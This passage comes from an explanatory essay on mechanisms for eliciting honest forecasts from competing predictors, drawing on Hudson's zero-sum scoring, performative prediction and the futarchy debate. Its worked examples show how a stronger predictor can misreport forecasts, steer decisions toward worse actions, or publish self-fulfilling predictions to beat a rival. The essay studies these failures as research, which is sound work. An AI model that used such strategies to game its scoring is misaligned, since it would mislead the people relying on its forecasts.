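| 0.50, 0.90 | 0.45, 0.90 | B; score 0; no loss | A; score 0.0025; loss 0.40 |

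With two actions, the stronger predictor never loses more by steering towards A under the averaging rule than under the optimistic one. Under the optimistic rule, it must report a higher figure for A than the weaker predictor reports for B. Under the averaging rule, it can report zero for B, so its figure for A only has to exceed the weaker predictor's figure for B minus that predictor's figure for A. In the second row, this lowers the required report for A from 0.80 to 0.75.

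In the third row, the averaging rule protects the decision maker from the weaker predictor's overconfidence, but only if the stronger predictor is honest. The weaker predictor's inflated 0.9 for A is then averaged with an honest 0.2, giving 0.55, and the decision maker correctly takes B. Under the optimistic rule, the inflated forecast would lead the decision maker to take A. However, under the averaging rule the stronger predictor earns nothing by being honest and can earn 0.49 by reporting zero for B.

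### Steering against a rival that knows nothing

Against a rival that reports 0.5 for everything, the stronger predictor again prefers predictable outcomes. Under the averaging rule, the rival adds the same amount to every action's average, so the stronger predictor's reports alone determine the ranking and therefore the decision. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.02 and B with probability 0.9. The stronger predictor's expected score is 0.16 if the decision maker takes B and 0.2304 if it takes A. By reporting 0.02 for A and zero for B, the stronger predictor can make the decision maker take A, which fails 98% of the time.

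Under the optimistic rule, both actions count as at least 0.5. The stronger predictor can lower B only to 0.5, which ties it with A. If ties go to B, the predictor has to report more than 0.5 for A to get A chosen. Its error is then slightly larger than its rival's, so it gains nothing and does better by being honest about B. With more actions, if it can't gain from ties, it can gain only from actions whose true chance is above 0.5. It gains most from the best of these, so its incentives match the decision maker's.

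If ties go to A, the protection disappears. The stronger predictor reports 0.5 for B and the truth for A, and the decision maker chooses A and loses 0.88. This loss equals the limit derived above, which is the sum of the rival's errors, 0.48 on A and 0.40 on B. The tie-breaking rule can therefore determine whether the optimistic rule works at all when the rival is completely uninformed.

### Rules that seek disagreement or pick a predictor at random

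Hudson also considers other decision rules. Under one, the decision maker takes an action on which the predictors disagree, if there is one, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. When the predictors have equal knowledge, this rule rewards honesty about every action, including those the decision maker doesn't take. But Hudson warns that even slight errors can make the choice unrelated to what the decision maker wants.

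A stronger predictor can easily exploit this. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.2 and action B with probability 0.9, and the weaker predictor reports 0.15 and 0.9. If the stronger predictor is honest, the two disagree only about A, so the decision maker takes A, and the probability of success is 0.7 lower than it would have been with B. If the weaker predictor is wrong about several actions, the stronger one can report the truth about the action it wants taken and copy the weaker predictor's forecasts for the rest.

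Under another rule, the decision maker picks one of the two predictors at random and takes the action it rates highest. Hudson proves that this also works when knowledge is equal. It does better than averaging in the example where B has a 0.9 chance and the weaker predictor is wrong only about A, by 0.05. The weaker predictor still rates B highest, so the decision maker takes B at least half the time and scores any lie about it. To rate A highest, the stronger predictor must report at least as high a chance for A as for B. The smallest loss comes from reporting about 0.7 for both, which lowers its score by 0.04 whichever action the decision maker takes. This is far more than the possible gain of 0.0025, so the lie isn't worthwhile.

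The protection depends on which option the weaker predictor favours. If the true values are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, but the weaker predictor reports 0.9 and 0.8, it favours A. The stronger predictor can then report the true 0.2 for A and a false 0.1 for B, so that both predictors favour A. The decision maker always takes A and never tests the false report about B.

### Are nearly equal predictors safe enough?

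Hudson has suggested that predictors of similar ability might end up with similar beliefs. Each would then struggle to guess where it has the advantage and would have little to gain from steering, so the expected loss might outweigh the gain. In 2023, he and his co-authors considered it an open question how small the gap between the predictors has to be for this to hold.

The calculations above give a partial answer. If the weaker predictor's error is never more than 0.05, the stronger one can't earn more than 0.0025 on any action. Under the optimistic rule and the quadratic score, the decision maker can't lose more than 0.1. If the maximum error falls to 0.01, the limit on the gain falls 25-fold to 0.0001, while the limit on the loss falls only fivefold to 0.02. The motive for steering therefore shrinks faster than the possible loss. Under the averaging rule, the motive shrinks just as fast,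 but the possible loss stays large.

Uncertainty about the rival also discourages steering. Suppose the true chances are 0.75 for A and 0.80 for B. The stronger predictor knows that its rival will report 0.65 for A, but not whether it will report 0.74 or 0.80 for B. Under the optimistic rule, the stronger predictor can try to steer the decision to A by reporting just under 0.75 for B. If the rival reports 0.74, the decision maker takes A and the stronger predictor scores 0.01, compared with 0.0036 for honesty. If the rival reports 0.80, the decision maker takes B and the stronger predictor scores about −0.0025, compared with 0 for honesty. Lying therefore has the higher expected score only if the probability that the rival reports 0.74 is above about 28%.

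Small errors are hard to detect from scores alone. If an event has an even chance and the rival reports 0.49, an honest stronger predictor gains about 0.01 when the event happens and loses about 0.01 when it doesn't, for an average advantage of only 0.0001. Its expected lead would take about 10,000 such events to match the typical random swing in its total. If the rival reports 0.40, about 100 events would be enough.

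Some evidence from people supports the idea that a rival discourages manipulation. Teschner and colleagues ran two online experiments with two urns of 100 balls, each containing either 32 or 68 black ones. They told participants how many black balls each urn held, then had them trade on the chance of drawing a black ball from each. In one version, the decision maker drew from whichever urn had the higher market price. Participants manipulated prices only when they traded alone, could move the prices far enough, and knew or could infer that the prices would largely determine the decision. The manipulation disappeared when the researchers added a second trader. They attribute this to the fact that traders were no longer guaranteed the last move, which made manipulation risky.

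The result fits the calculation about uncertainty, but it is weak evidence about AI systems. Participants traded for eight rounds and earned about $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work. People may ignore a complicated strategy when so little money is at stake, but a system trained on millions of scored forecasts could learn to use it.

Hudson doubts that near-equality would protect against sufficiently powerful models and sees it as a stopgap at best. His doubt seems justified, because a model that can see or simulate its rival's forecasts can learn about the rival's errors by comparing those forecasts with its own, which is faster than learning from scores. Working out where a rival will be wrong is also a prediction problem, so better predictors should be better at it. And a model that perfectly maximises its expected score will take a gain of even 0.0001 if there is no offsetting loss.

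The argument also assumes that a rival's small errors lead to small rewards, which depends on how the designer scales the score. Hudson and colleagues designed a mechanism for agents with the same beliefs that multiplies the prediction score if the two agents' forecasts, taken separately, would lead to different actions. With the quadratic score and yes/no outcomes, the multiplier is 8 divided by the square of the agents' disagreement about the action taken. If an honest stronger predictor's rival were off by 0.05, the multiplier would be 3,200, turning an expected gain of 0.0025 into 8. The expected gain would also be 8 if the rival were off by 0.01. If one agent knew more than the other, it could earn this reward by suppressing the better action, however small its advantage.

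## Does honesty survive when each predictor has private evidence?

In the calculations so far, the weaker predictor did not adjust its beliefs for what its rival might know. A rational predictor would take its rival's evidence into account. If two such predictors share a prior and each has a private signal, each can have a reason to misreport its beliefs, even if neither makes mistakes.

Hudson ran into an obstacle when he tried to extend his theorem to predictors with private evidence. A forecast for an action affects the scores only if the decision maker takes that action. The decision depends on both predictors' reports, so it reveals something about what the other predictor saw. A predictor therefore does best to forecast how the action will turn out in the cases where the decision maker takes it, which can differ from how it expects the action to turn out overall.

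Write p for a predictor's report on action A, w for its rival's report, and y for the outcome. Given the predictor's own signal, its expected score from A is

P(A taken) × E[(w − y)² − (p − y)² | A taken].

If changing p doesn't affect when the decision maker takes A, it changes only the term (p − y)². The best p is then the probability of success given the predictor's own signal and the fact that the decision maker takes A. An honest report uses only the signal. When both predictors have the same information, this makes no difference, because the rival's report adds no information.

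### An example with two private signals

Action A has a 0.5 prior chance of success. Each predictor sees a good or bad signal about A that is right two times in three, and the two signals' errors are independent. The alternative, B, is a routine option that everyone knows has a 0.55 chance of success. The decision maker asks only about A, follows the optimistic rule, and takes B in a tie.

A predictor with a good signal believes A has a 2/3 chance, and one with a bad signal believes 1/3. Anyone who saw both signals would put the chance at 0.8 if both were good, 0.5 if they conflicted, and 0.2 if both were bad. The decision maker should therefore take A only if both signals are good.

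A predictor with a good signal can ensure that A is taken by reporting 2/3, whatever its rival reports. It then learns nothing about its rival's signal from the decision, so its best report above 0.55 is its honest belief.

If a predictor with a bad signal reports 0.55 or less, the decision maker takes A only when the rival has a good signal. In those cases the signals conflict and the true chance is 1/2, so the predictor's best report is 1/2, although it believes the chance is 1/3.

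| Signals | How often | Chance of success for A, given both signals | Reports for A | Action taken | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 5 in 18 | 0.8 | 2/3 and 2/3 | A | A |
| One good, one bad | 8 in 18 | 0.5 | 2/3 and 1/2 | A | B |
| Both bad | 5 in 18 | 0.2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | B | B |

These reports form an equilibrium. A predictor with a bad signal expects to gain about 0.012 by reporting 1/2. It would expect zero if it honestly reported 1/3, and a loss of about 0.007 if it reported just over 0.55, because the decision maker would then take A every time. A predictor with a good signal expects to lose about 0.012, because it is too optimistic whenever its rival has a bad signal. If it lowered its report to 0.55, the decision maker would take A only when both signals were good and the true chance was 0.8, and the predictor's expected loss would rise to about 0.025.

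The decision maker takes the wrong action whenever the signals conflict, which happens 4 times in 9, and each mistake lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points. The project succeeds about 59.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for someone who saw both signals and 55% for someone who always took B. The predictors are still worth consulting, but the decision maker loses about a third of the improvement their evidence could have provided.

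The equilibrium depends on the decision maker fixing B's value at 0.55. If the predictors also forecast B, a predictor with a good signal can report just under 2/3 for both actions. The decision maker then takes A only if the rival also reports 2/3 for A, and otherwise takes B. This halves the predictor's expected loss, to about 0.006. Private evidence about A therefore gives the predictor a reason to lie about B, even though both predictors have the same information about B.

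### Other ways of combining the forecasts

The optimistic rule leads to wrong decisions in this example because one high forecast is enough for the decision maker to choose A. The averaging rule looks better. With honest reports, the average forecast for A is 2/3 if both signals are good, 1/2 if they conflict and 1/3 if both are bad, so the decision maker would choose correctly every time.

But honest reports are not an equilibrium under the averaging rule either. Suppose a predictor with a bad signal reports 1/2 instead of 1/3. If its rival has a good signal and reports 2/3, the average rises to about 0.58 and the decision maker takes A. The true chance is 1/2, so the predictor with the bad signal is exactly right and its rival is off by 1/6. If the rival also has a bad signal, the average stays below 0.55, so the false report does not lower the predictor's score. The false report again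 gains about 0.012 on average. The predictor with the bad signal gains by getting A taken because it knows that a rival with a good signal will overestimate the chance.

The decision maker could instead require both forecasts for A to be above 0.55. A predictor with a good signal would then know that its forecast counted only if its rival's signal was also good, and would want to report 0.8. But a predictor with a bad signal could report just over 0.55 and get A taken whenever its rival reported 0.8. The true chance in those cases is 0.5, so the false report would gain about 0.039 on average, three times as much as under the other two rules.

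### When only one predictor has a signal

Now suppose only one predictor sees a signal about A, while the other knows only the prior of 0.5. The decision maker again uses the optimistic rule and fixes B at 0.55. The informed predictor honestly reports 2/3 or 1/3.

If the uninformed predictor reports 0.55 or less, the decision maker takes A only after a good signal, when the true chance is 2/3. A report of 2/3 would be accurate in those cases, but any report above 0.55 would lead the decision maker to take A after a bad signal too, when the true chance is 1/3. The uninformed predictor therefore does best to report exactly 0.55, the highest report that still lets its rival's report determine the decision. Its expected loss is then about 0.007, half the loss from reporting its honest belief of 0.5 and well below the loss of about 0.056 from reporting 2/3.

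The informed predictor has no reason to lie in response. After a bad signal, it would have to report more than 0.55 to get A taken, and its error would then be slightly larger than its rival's. The decision is correct after either signal. The only harm is that the uninformed predictor's forecast no longer shows what that predictor believes. As before, this holds only if the predictors don't forecast B. If they did, the uninformed one could halve its loss again by reporting about 0.61 for both actions.

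### The winner's curse

Bidders at auctions face a similar problem. Suppose several oil companies bid for the right to drill in the same place, and each has its own estimate of how much oil is there. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. So a company that bids what it thinks the oil is worth will tend to overpay when it wins, which economists call the winner's curse. A careful bidder estimates the oil's value on the assumption that it will win, which would mean its rivals had lower estimates, and so it bids less.

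The same reasoning leads the pessimistic predictor in the example to raise its forecast from 1/3 to 1/2. Whereas winning an auction means that the other bidders were less hopeful, the decision to take A means that this predictor's rival was more hopeful.

The decision maker suffers the usual winner's curse. Whenever it takes A under the optimistic rule, the more favourable forecast is 2/3, but A succeeds in only 8 out of 13 of those cases, or about 62%. Although each optimistic forecast honestly reports what one predictor believes, choosing by the highest forecast leads to results that fall short of that forecast on average.

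### The dispute over futarchy

Economists and bloggers have argued about the same effect in markets. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional markets to advise on decisions, and he later called the idea futarchy when applied to government. Traders bet on what will happen if the decision maker takes a given action. If the decision maker does something else, the market refunds their money, much like leaving a forecast unscored.

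The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2025), in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argued that such markets give the wrong probabilities. Suppose you think a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads. You would pay about $0.40 for a contract that pays $1 for heads. Now suppose that a supercomputer will first scan the coin, and you get your money back unless the scan puts the chance of heads above one half. You should be willing to pay at least $0.50, because you keep the contract only if heads is more likely than not. Dynomight argues that replacing the scanner with a market produces a weaker version of the same effect, since other traders may know more than you do.

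The effect can even reverse the ranking of two options. Coin A has a known 60% chance of heads. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. The decision maker will flip whichever coin has the higher price. Coin A is the better choice on current evidence, but traders will pay more for B if they expect someone to find out which side it lands on. If that side is tails, B's price will fall and they will get their money back.

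Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't solve the problem for a market that refunds bets whenever its final price is too low. Two traders might agree about what will happen if the price ends up high enough, but disagree about what would happen otherwise. No payout depends on the point they disagree about, so they should bid the same amount even though their overall beliefs about the action differ.

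The worked example with two signals has the same feature. A predictor with a bad signal thinks that A has a 0.5 chance if its rival's signal is good and a 0.2 chance if its rival's signal is also bad. If the 0.2 were 0.02, the predictor's overall belief would fall from 0.33 to about 0.23, but its best report would still be 0.5. But the theorem doesn't settle the question for two predictors. It assumes a full refund and concerns payouts that must work for any beliefs a trader might have. Two predictors with a shared prior can hold only certain beliefs, and a joint score can depend on both reports.

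#### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices in the two-coin example would be badly biased and that basing decisions on a naive reading of them would be a mistake. He calls the effect "decision selection bias" and says he has discussed it since 1999. In his view, it arises only when new information arrives after traders set prices and before somebody makes the decision.

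His remedy is to prevent that order by letting people who have the decision maker's information trade, and by having the decision maker announce the decision just before making it, so that traders needn't worry about later news. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market can offer waiting as a third option at each step.

Hanson's earlier post *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which a company's board knows more than the traders about whether to dismiss the chief executive. The market prices favour keeping the executive, although dismissal is better on the traders' own evidence. Hanson designed the example as a worst case and argued that most patterns of uncertainty don't produce this reversal.

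Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction-market site Manifold, turned the two-coin example into a real market in which the truth about coin B would come out 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, in the site's newsletter, traders soon pushed coin B up to about 90%, as Dynomight had predicted. After the truth came out, closing prices reflected the coins' real chances, which supports Hanson's point about timing.

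Dynomight then described a version in which the bias can last until the close. Each day, the market has a 1 in 30 chance of closing at once and an equal chance of revealing the truth about coin B. Half the time, therefore, the market closes before anyone learns the truth. If coin B has the higher price, the decision maker flips it in all of those cases, and in 59% of the others. A contract on coin B is then worth

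0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ $0.74

before the truth comes out. In Dynomight's version the harm is small, because coin A is better by only one percentage point. But a price of $0.74 would also beat a coin with a known 70% chance of heads. If the market closed early, the decision maker would then flip coin B and lose 11 percentage points.

The newsletter compares this to gerrymandering and calls it a design problem of the kind every system of government has. It also reports a second test, in which traders on Manifold chose the moves in a best-of-seven match of rock paper scissors and won 4–3. This is very weak evidence, as the newsletter largely acknowledges, because random moves would win such a match half the time.

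#### The bidder who tips the decision

In a comment on Dynomight's post, the AI researcher Nate Soares objected that the argument fails for whoever pushes a price over the threshold. A trader can bid a little above its own estimate as long as somebody better informed will decide whether the bet goes ahead. If the trader's own bid pushes the price over, the decision no longer shows that anyone else has good news. Dynomight accepted that a trader who knows it will be the last to bid should bid honestly, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last moment.

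Both arguments apply to the example with two signals. The predictor with a good signal can get the decision maker to take A without its rival's help, so it reports its true belief of 2/3, as Soares's argument implies. The predictor with a bad signal leaves the decision to its rival and inflates its forecast, as Dynomight's argument implies. In the one-signal example, the uninformed predictor stops at 0.55 to avoid tipping the decision. The decision maker in the two-signal example takes the wrong action whenever the signals conflict. Soares's suggestion that markets might still put the highest price on the best action, even if their prices for the other actions were wrong, therefore doesn't extend to two predictors who report once.

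Hanson's remedy also fails for a single round of forecasts. Each predictor reports without seeing the other's report, and the decision maker then uses both. For each predictor, the other's report is therefore new information that arrives after its own forecast and before the decision, which is the order Hanson warns against. Traders in a market can respond to each other's bids before it closes. Predictors could do something similar over repeated rounds, but this raises other problems, which a later section discusses.

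#### Does the bias survive if the market decides?

A later forum post, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that the bias remains even if the market makes the decision itself. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on an enormous bronze bull in Times Square, which would do slightly more harm than good. If traders believe that the market would approve the statue only when the economy was strong, they will expect prosperity to follow approval and bid accordingly, so the market may approve it. The market could also reject a useful bailout, because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming.

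In the post's simple model, the economy is good or bad, and the market approves the policy with probability a in good times and 1 − a in bad times. If good and bad times are equally likely, approval makes the policy look better than it is by (2a − 1) times the difference in welfare between them. With a difference of 0.5, which the post uses for the statue, and a = 0.6, the boost is 0.1. A policy that did less harm than that would appear to do good. If approval is unrelated to the economy, a is 0.5 and the boost is zero.

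The model assumes a link between approval and the economy without deriving it from how traders behave. It therefore shows how much damage such a link would do, but not that markets would create one. The post argues that traders could sustain the link as a kind of shared superstition, and that the bias would be worst when traders individually knew little, which is when a market should be most useful.

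The post's main evidence from practice is a study by Cowgill and Zitzewitz of markets inside the car maker Ford, where employees bet on how customers would respond to new features if Ford tested them. High prices were about right, but low and intermediate prices were much too high. The post suggests that sceptical traders assumed a feature must have some merit if Ford chose to test it. The same pattern appears in the example with two signals, where the optimist reports honestly and the pessimist reports too high a figure. But Ford told the researchers that some features were never shown to customers and that it may have cancelled those bets, in which case the low prices weren't necessarily wrong.

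### Why seeking out disagreement fails

The problem comes from forecasts that nobody scores, so the decision maker might try to test the forecasts that look doubtful. The previous section's rule does this by taking an action on which the predictors disagree. Hudson proves that when the predictors have equal knowledge, the only equilibrium under this rule is for them to be honest about every action.

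Suppose one predictor is honest about every action. If the other lies, the two disagree only about the actions it lies about. The decision maker takes one of those actions, and the liar loses. The predictors can't agree on a lie either. If both report 0.1 for an action whose true chance is 0.5, either one can switch to 0.5. The decision maker then takes that action because the predictors disagree about it, and the one that switched gains 0.16.

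This works because a disagreement proves somebody has lied. Once the predictors have different evidence, or make even tiny errors, honest predictors disagree too. If the predictors disagree slightly about every action, the rule allows every action and gives no reason to prefer the good ones.

The decision maker could ignore small disagreements, but private evidence can produce large ones. In the example with two signals, honest forecasts for A differ by 1/3 whenever the signals conflict. A decision maker who ignored differences of that size would also ignore lies of that size, but one who acted on those differences would take A in exactly the cases where B is better.

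### Could any rule secure honesty?

Hudson spent a significant part of his project looking for a score and a decision rule that would make honest reporting optimal for predictors with private information. He came to doubt that such a combination exists, though he has not proved that it doesn't.

Hudson's earlier results narrow the search. A rule for private information would also have to work when the predictors have equal knowledge, since that is the special case in which their private signals contain no information. His converse theorem shows that, among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones can work in that case whatever the decision maker wants, so the remaining choice is the decision rule. If the rule uses one predictor's evidence about an action to decide whether to take it, the decision gives the other predictor new information. If the rule ignores that evidence, the decision maker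 loses the benefit of asking two predictors. One known solution (covered in a later section) is to randomise over all the actions and scale up the payments for unlikely ones. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes this as making each forecast pay as if its action were certain to be tested.

Despite his doubts, Hudson expected that any solution would more likely be a proof that the existing zero-sum mechanism is good enough than a more complicated mechanism. He also thought there was a decent chance that no solution was possible. In the version published in 2025, he suggests studying how the predictors' incentives change as they learn each other's information.

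The example with two signals shows that, with a single round of forecasts, zero-sum scoring doesn't make honesty optimal under either the optimistic or the averaging rule, even for two perfectly rational predictors with equally good evidence. The mechanism could still be good enough if the resulting decisions were close to the best available. In the example, the decision maker loses 2.2 percentage points in the probability of success on average, but nobody has proved a general limit on that loss when both predictors have private signals.

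## What changes when the published forecast itself moves the outcome?

Asking for a separate forecast for each action works only if somebody can list the actions. A newspaper that forecasts a bank run can't do this, because thousands of depositors will each decide what to do after reading the forecast. The newspaper can only publish a single forecast, p, and the run then happens with a probability f(p) that depends on how readers react.

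Reactions to a forecast can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on performative prediction, gives two examples from hospitals. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will probably return, the hospital may provide follow-up care that makes a return less likely, so f falls as p rises. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw treatment and make death more likely, so f rises with p.

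### Fixed points

A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it, so f(p) = p. A yes/no event has at least one fixed point if f is continuous, meaning it never jumps. It has exactly one if the slope of f stays between −1 and 1 by some margin. The intensive-care example has none, because the risk of death jumps from 90% down to 20% when the forecast passes 70%.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe the bank run with the formula

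f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the newspaper forecasts a 10% chance of a run, the chance is 10%. If it forecasts 90%, the chance is 90%. Both forecasts are honest, but one of them probably ruins the bank.

A lone predictor would choose neither of these honest forecasts. With the quadratic score, it expects −0.09 from either. If it reports that a run is certain, the chance of a run rises to 94.6% and its expected score is −0.054, the highest available. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when there is only one fixed point. If f(p) = 0.3 + 0.3(p − 0.3), the only accurate forecast is 0.3, but the best-scoring report is 0.15, which makes the true probability 0.255. Oesterheld and colleagues found earlier that a lone predictor's best report is usually not a fixed point.

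They also prove that a designer who knows a limit on the slope of f can choose a scoring rule that makes the best report for a yes/no event as accurate as desired. Such a rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can achieve the same accuracy.

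### Publishing one forecast and hiding the others

Hudson adapted zero-sum scoring to this setting. The organiser chooses one predictor in advance, called the public predictor, and publishes its forecast. The other predictors, called hidden predictors, see this forecast and then submit their own, which stay secret until everyone knows the outcome. The scoring is still zero-sum.

A hidden forecast can't affect the outcome, so a hidden predictor does best to report what it believes f(p) to be. If it knows f, its error is zero, and the public predictor's expected score is

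−(p − f(p))².

The public predictor can score at most zero, which it achieves by publishing a fixed point. In the bank-run example, announcing that a run is certain would now score about −0.003. Hudson proves that if a fixed point exists and the predictors are equally informed, they all report the same fixed point in every equilibrium. If there are several fixed points, no predictor prefers one to another.

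Treutlein and Hudson had reached fixed points without a rival, in a forum post that later became part of the 2023 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues. They compared a lone predictor's score with that of an imaginary expert who sees each published forecast and knows what probability it will produce. They showed that the predictor's average shortfall against the expert disappears over time only if its average error does. A hidden predictor that knows f plays the same role as the expert. If the hidden predictor is wrong about f, the public predictor is compared with a faulty standard.

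Their post also describes a predictor that repeatedly replaces its forecast with the probability that results from publishing it. If the newspaper did this over a series of similar situations, its forecasts would settle at 0.1 when they started below 0.6 and at 0.9 when they started above it. The starting forecast would decide what happened to the bank, even though nobody chose that result to improve a score.

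Hudson regards his own arrangement as second best, because it doesn't favour good fixed points over bad ones. He doesn't think we can rely on people to prevent a bad outcome and so make a forecast of it wrong. The arrangement's main advantage over asking about every possible action is that it is closer to how people get predictions from models today.

It also helps little when no fixed point exists. In the intensive-care example, the public predictor's best report is still exactly 70%, which leaves the patient with a 90% chance of dying. That report is off by 0.2, while any report above 70% would be off by more than 0.5.

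#### Choosing the published forecast at random

Hudson shows that the result can fail if the organiser picks the published forecast at random, which might seem fairer. For any fixed point that doesn't give every outcome the same probability, there is some continuous f for which the predictors would not all settle on it.

With two equally informed predictors and the quadratic score, the reason is easy to see. Suppose both submit forecasts at the same time and a coin toss decides which one the organiser publishes. If one predictor reports a fixed point r, the other expects to gain

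(p − r)(f(p) − p)

by reporting p. This is positive if readers' reactions carry the probability past p, further away from r. In the bank-run example, suppose the first predictor reports 0.1 and the second reports 0.75. If the organiser publishes 0.75, the chance of a run becomes about 0.77, and the second predictor wins by about 0.451. If the organiser publishes 0.1, the second predictor loses by about 0.423. It therefore gains about 0.014 on average. Similar deviations pay against 0.6 and 0.9, so none of the three fixed points is an equilibrium. Even a fixed point at 0.5, which Hudson's theorem leaves out, fails under the quadratic score if the slope of f there is above 1.

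### When the hidden predictor is wrong

Now suppose that only the public predictor knows f. Its expected score is the hidden predictor's squared error minus its own, and both errors depend on the forecast it publishes. A straight line is the simplest case:

f(p) = 0.5 + a(p − 0.5).

The slope a measures how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. Unless a is exactly 1, the only fixed point is 0.5. The hidden predictor believes that the slope is b, so it sees p and reports 0.5 + b(p − 0.5). The public predictor's expected score is then

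[(a − b)² − (1 − a)²](p − 0.5)².

The public predictor does best to publish 0.5 if the part in square brackets is negative, and to move as far from 0.5 as possible, to 0 or 1, if it is positive. The predictor therefore gains by leaving the fixed point only when |a − b| is greater than |1 − a|.

| True slope a | Hidden predictor's belief b | Best report | Resulting probability | Public predictor's expected score |
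|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0 or 1 | 0.025 or 0.975 | 0.0006 |

In the second row, the hidden predictor thinks the forecast has no influence and always reports 0.5. If the public predictor publishes 1, the true probability becomes 0.9. Its own error is 0.1 and its rival's is 0.4, so it expects to gain 0.4² − 0.1² = 0.15. Publishing 0 would earn it the same amount, so it has no reason to prefer making the event very likely or very unlikely, even if readers care a great deal. A lone predictor would make the same choice, and this is true whenever the rival always reports 0.5.

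In the third row, the hidden predictor is nearly right about the slope, and honesty survives. The first row shows a forecast that makes the predicted outcome less likely, such as a prediction that a patient will return to hospital. Such forecasts are hard to exploit because the public predictor's error grows quickly as its forecast moves away from the fixed point. With a slope of −0.5, the hidden predictor would have to be wrong about the slope by more than 1.5 for honesty to fail.

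Strongly self-fulfilling forecasts are much easier to exploit. In the last row, the hidden predictor's error is never more than 0.035, but the public predictor can still gain by turning an even chance into near certainty. Its published forecast is off by only 0.025, so readers would have little reason to complain about its accuracy.

As before, the public predictor won't publish a forecast with a larger error than its rival's, because it can always publish the fixed point instead. If the rival's error is never more than e and the slope a is between 0 and 1, the best published forecast is at most e/(1 − a) from the fixed point. With a slope of 0.95, this limit is 20e. By contrast, under the optimistic rule with separate forecasts for each action, the decision maker's loss can't exceed the sum of two of the weaker predictor's errors.

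Every row of the table has only one fixed point, yet in two rows the public predictor departs from it. The discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the forum version of the 2023 result, suggests that having one fixed point is probably safer than having several. This is reasonable when the predictors are equally informed, because they would have to settle on that one.

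#### Small errors that don't depend on the slope

Even when the hidden predictor is nearly right about the slope, another small error can move the public forecast. Suppose a = 0.8 and b = 0.7, as in the third row, but the hidden predictor's forecasts are also 0.05 too low, so it reports 0.45 + 0.7(p − 0.5). If the public predictor publishes 0.5, it gains 0.0025. Publishing a higher figure increases the hidden predictor's error, because the hidden predictor also underestimates the slope. The best report is about 0.67, which raises the gain to about 0.0033 and moves the true probability by about 13 percentage points, from 0.5 to 0.63.

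If the hidden predictor had the slope right, its error would be 0.05 whatever the public predictor published, and 0.5 would again be the best report. So the public predictor gains by moving away from the fixed point only if the hidden predictor's error changes with the published forecast. If it does, and the hidden predictor is also wrong at the fixed point, moving at least a little away from that point almost always helps the public predictor. The effect grows quickly as the hidden predictor's belief about the slope gets worse. If b is 0.65 instead of 0.7, the best report is about 0.93 and the true probability becomes 0.84.

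#### Choosing among several fixed points

With several fixed points, a stronger public predictor can do damage while being honest. Its own error is zero at any fixed point, so it gains most at the one where the hidden predictor's error is largest. In the bank-run example, suppose the hidden predictor doesn't account for panics and always reports 0.1. The public predictor can honestly publish either 0.1, which gains it nothing, or 0.9, which gains it 0.64. It gains even more, about 0.71, by announcing that a run is certain.

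If the hidden predictor always reported 0.9 instead, the public predictor would want to keep depositors calm.

### A rival that copies

So far, the hidden predictor has used its own model regardless of the public forecast. But it sees that forecast before it answers and could copy it instead. Both predictors would then have the same error and score zero. A hidden predictor that knows it is weaker can therefore always avoid losing, and the public predictor can't expect to gain against a rival that uses this option well.

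Copying also takes away the public predictor's reason to be accurate. Suppose the slope is 0.5, the fixed point is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, and only the public predictor knows which. Suppose also that the hidden predictor will copy any forecast between 0.4 and 0.6. Publishing the true fixed point is an equilibrium, and both predictors score zero. But publishing 0.5 in either case is also an equilibrium, and readers then don't benefit from what the public predictor knows. The true probability is 0.45 or 0.55, the hidden predictor can't tell which, and both predictors again expect to score zero.

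### Letting the weaker predictor publish

The organiser can remove the incentive to steer by publishing the weaker predictor's forecast and keeping the stronger one's hidden. If the hidden predictor knows f, it sees the published forecast p and reports f(p) exactly. This leaves no errors for the weaker predictor to profit from, so it can only try to reduce its own, which it does by looking for a fixed point. In the example with a = 0.8 and b = 0, the weaker predictor publishes 0.5, which is correct, whereas the stronger one would have published 0 or 1.

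The drawback is that the public gets the poorer forecast, while the better one stays secret until it is too late to use. Suppose the weaker predictor believes that the slope is 0.7 and puts every probability 0.05 too low, as in the earlier example. It publishes 0.33, the forecast it expects to be correct, and the true probability becomes about 0.37. The stronger predictor would have pushed the true probability equally far above 0.5, so switching roles gains nothing in this case. If the weaker predictor instead believes that the slope is 0.65, switching helps a lot. It publishes 0.36 and the true probability becomes 0.39, compared with 0.84 if the stronger predictor's forecast were public.

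The weaker predictor also has to accept that its rival knows better. Suppose the true slope is 0.5, but the weaker predictor, whose forecast is public, is sure that it is 0.8 and thinks its hidden rival is mistaken. It will publish 0 or 1, expecting to gain 0.0125, but will lose 0.0625 because the rival is right.

A weaker predictor that accepts its position may still prefer one fixed point to another. Suppose it knows that a forecast of 0.1 leaves the chance of a bank run at 0.1, but thinks a forecast of 0.9 is equally likely to produce a chance of 0.8 or 1. It expects to lose nothing with the first forecast and 0.01 with the second, so it will publish 0.1, the forecast whose effect it understands better. This is good for the bank, but the predictor would have the same preference if the better-understood forecast were the harmful one.

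### Research on several interacting models

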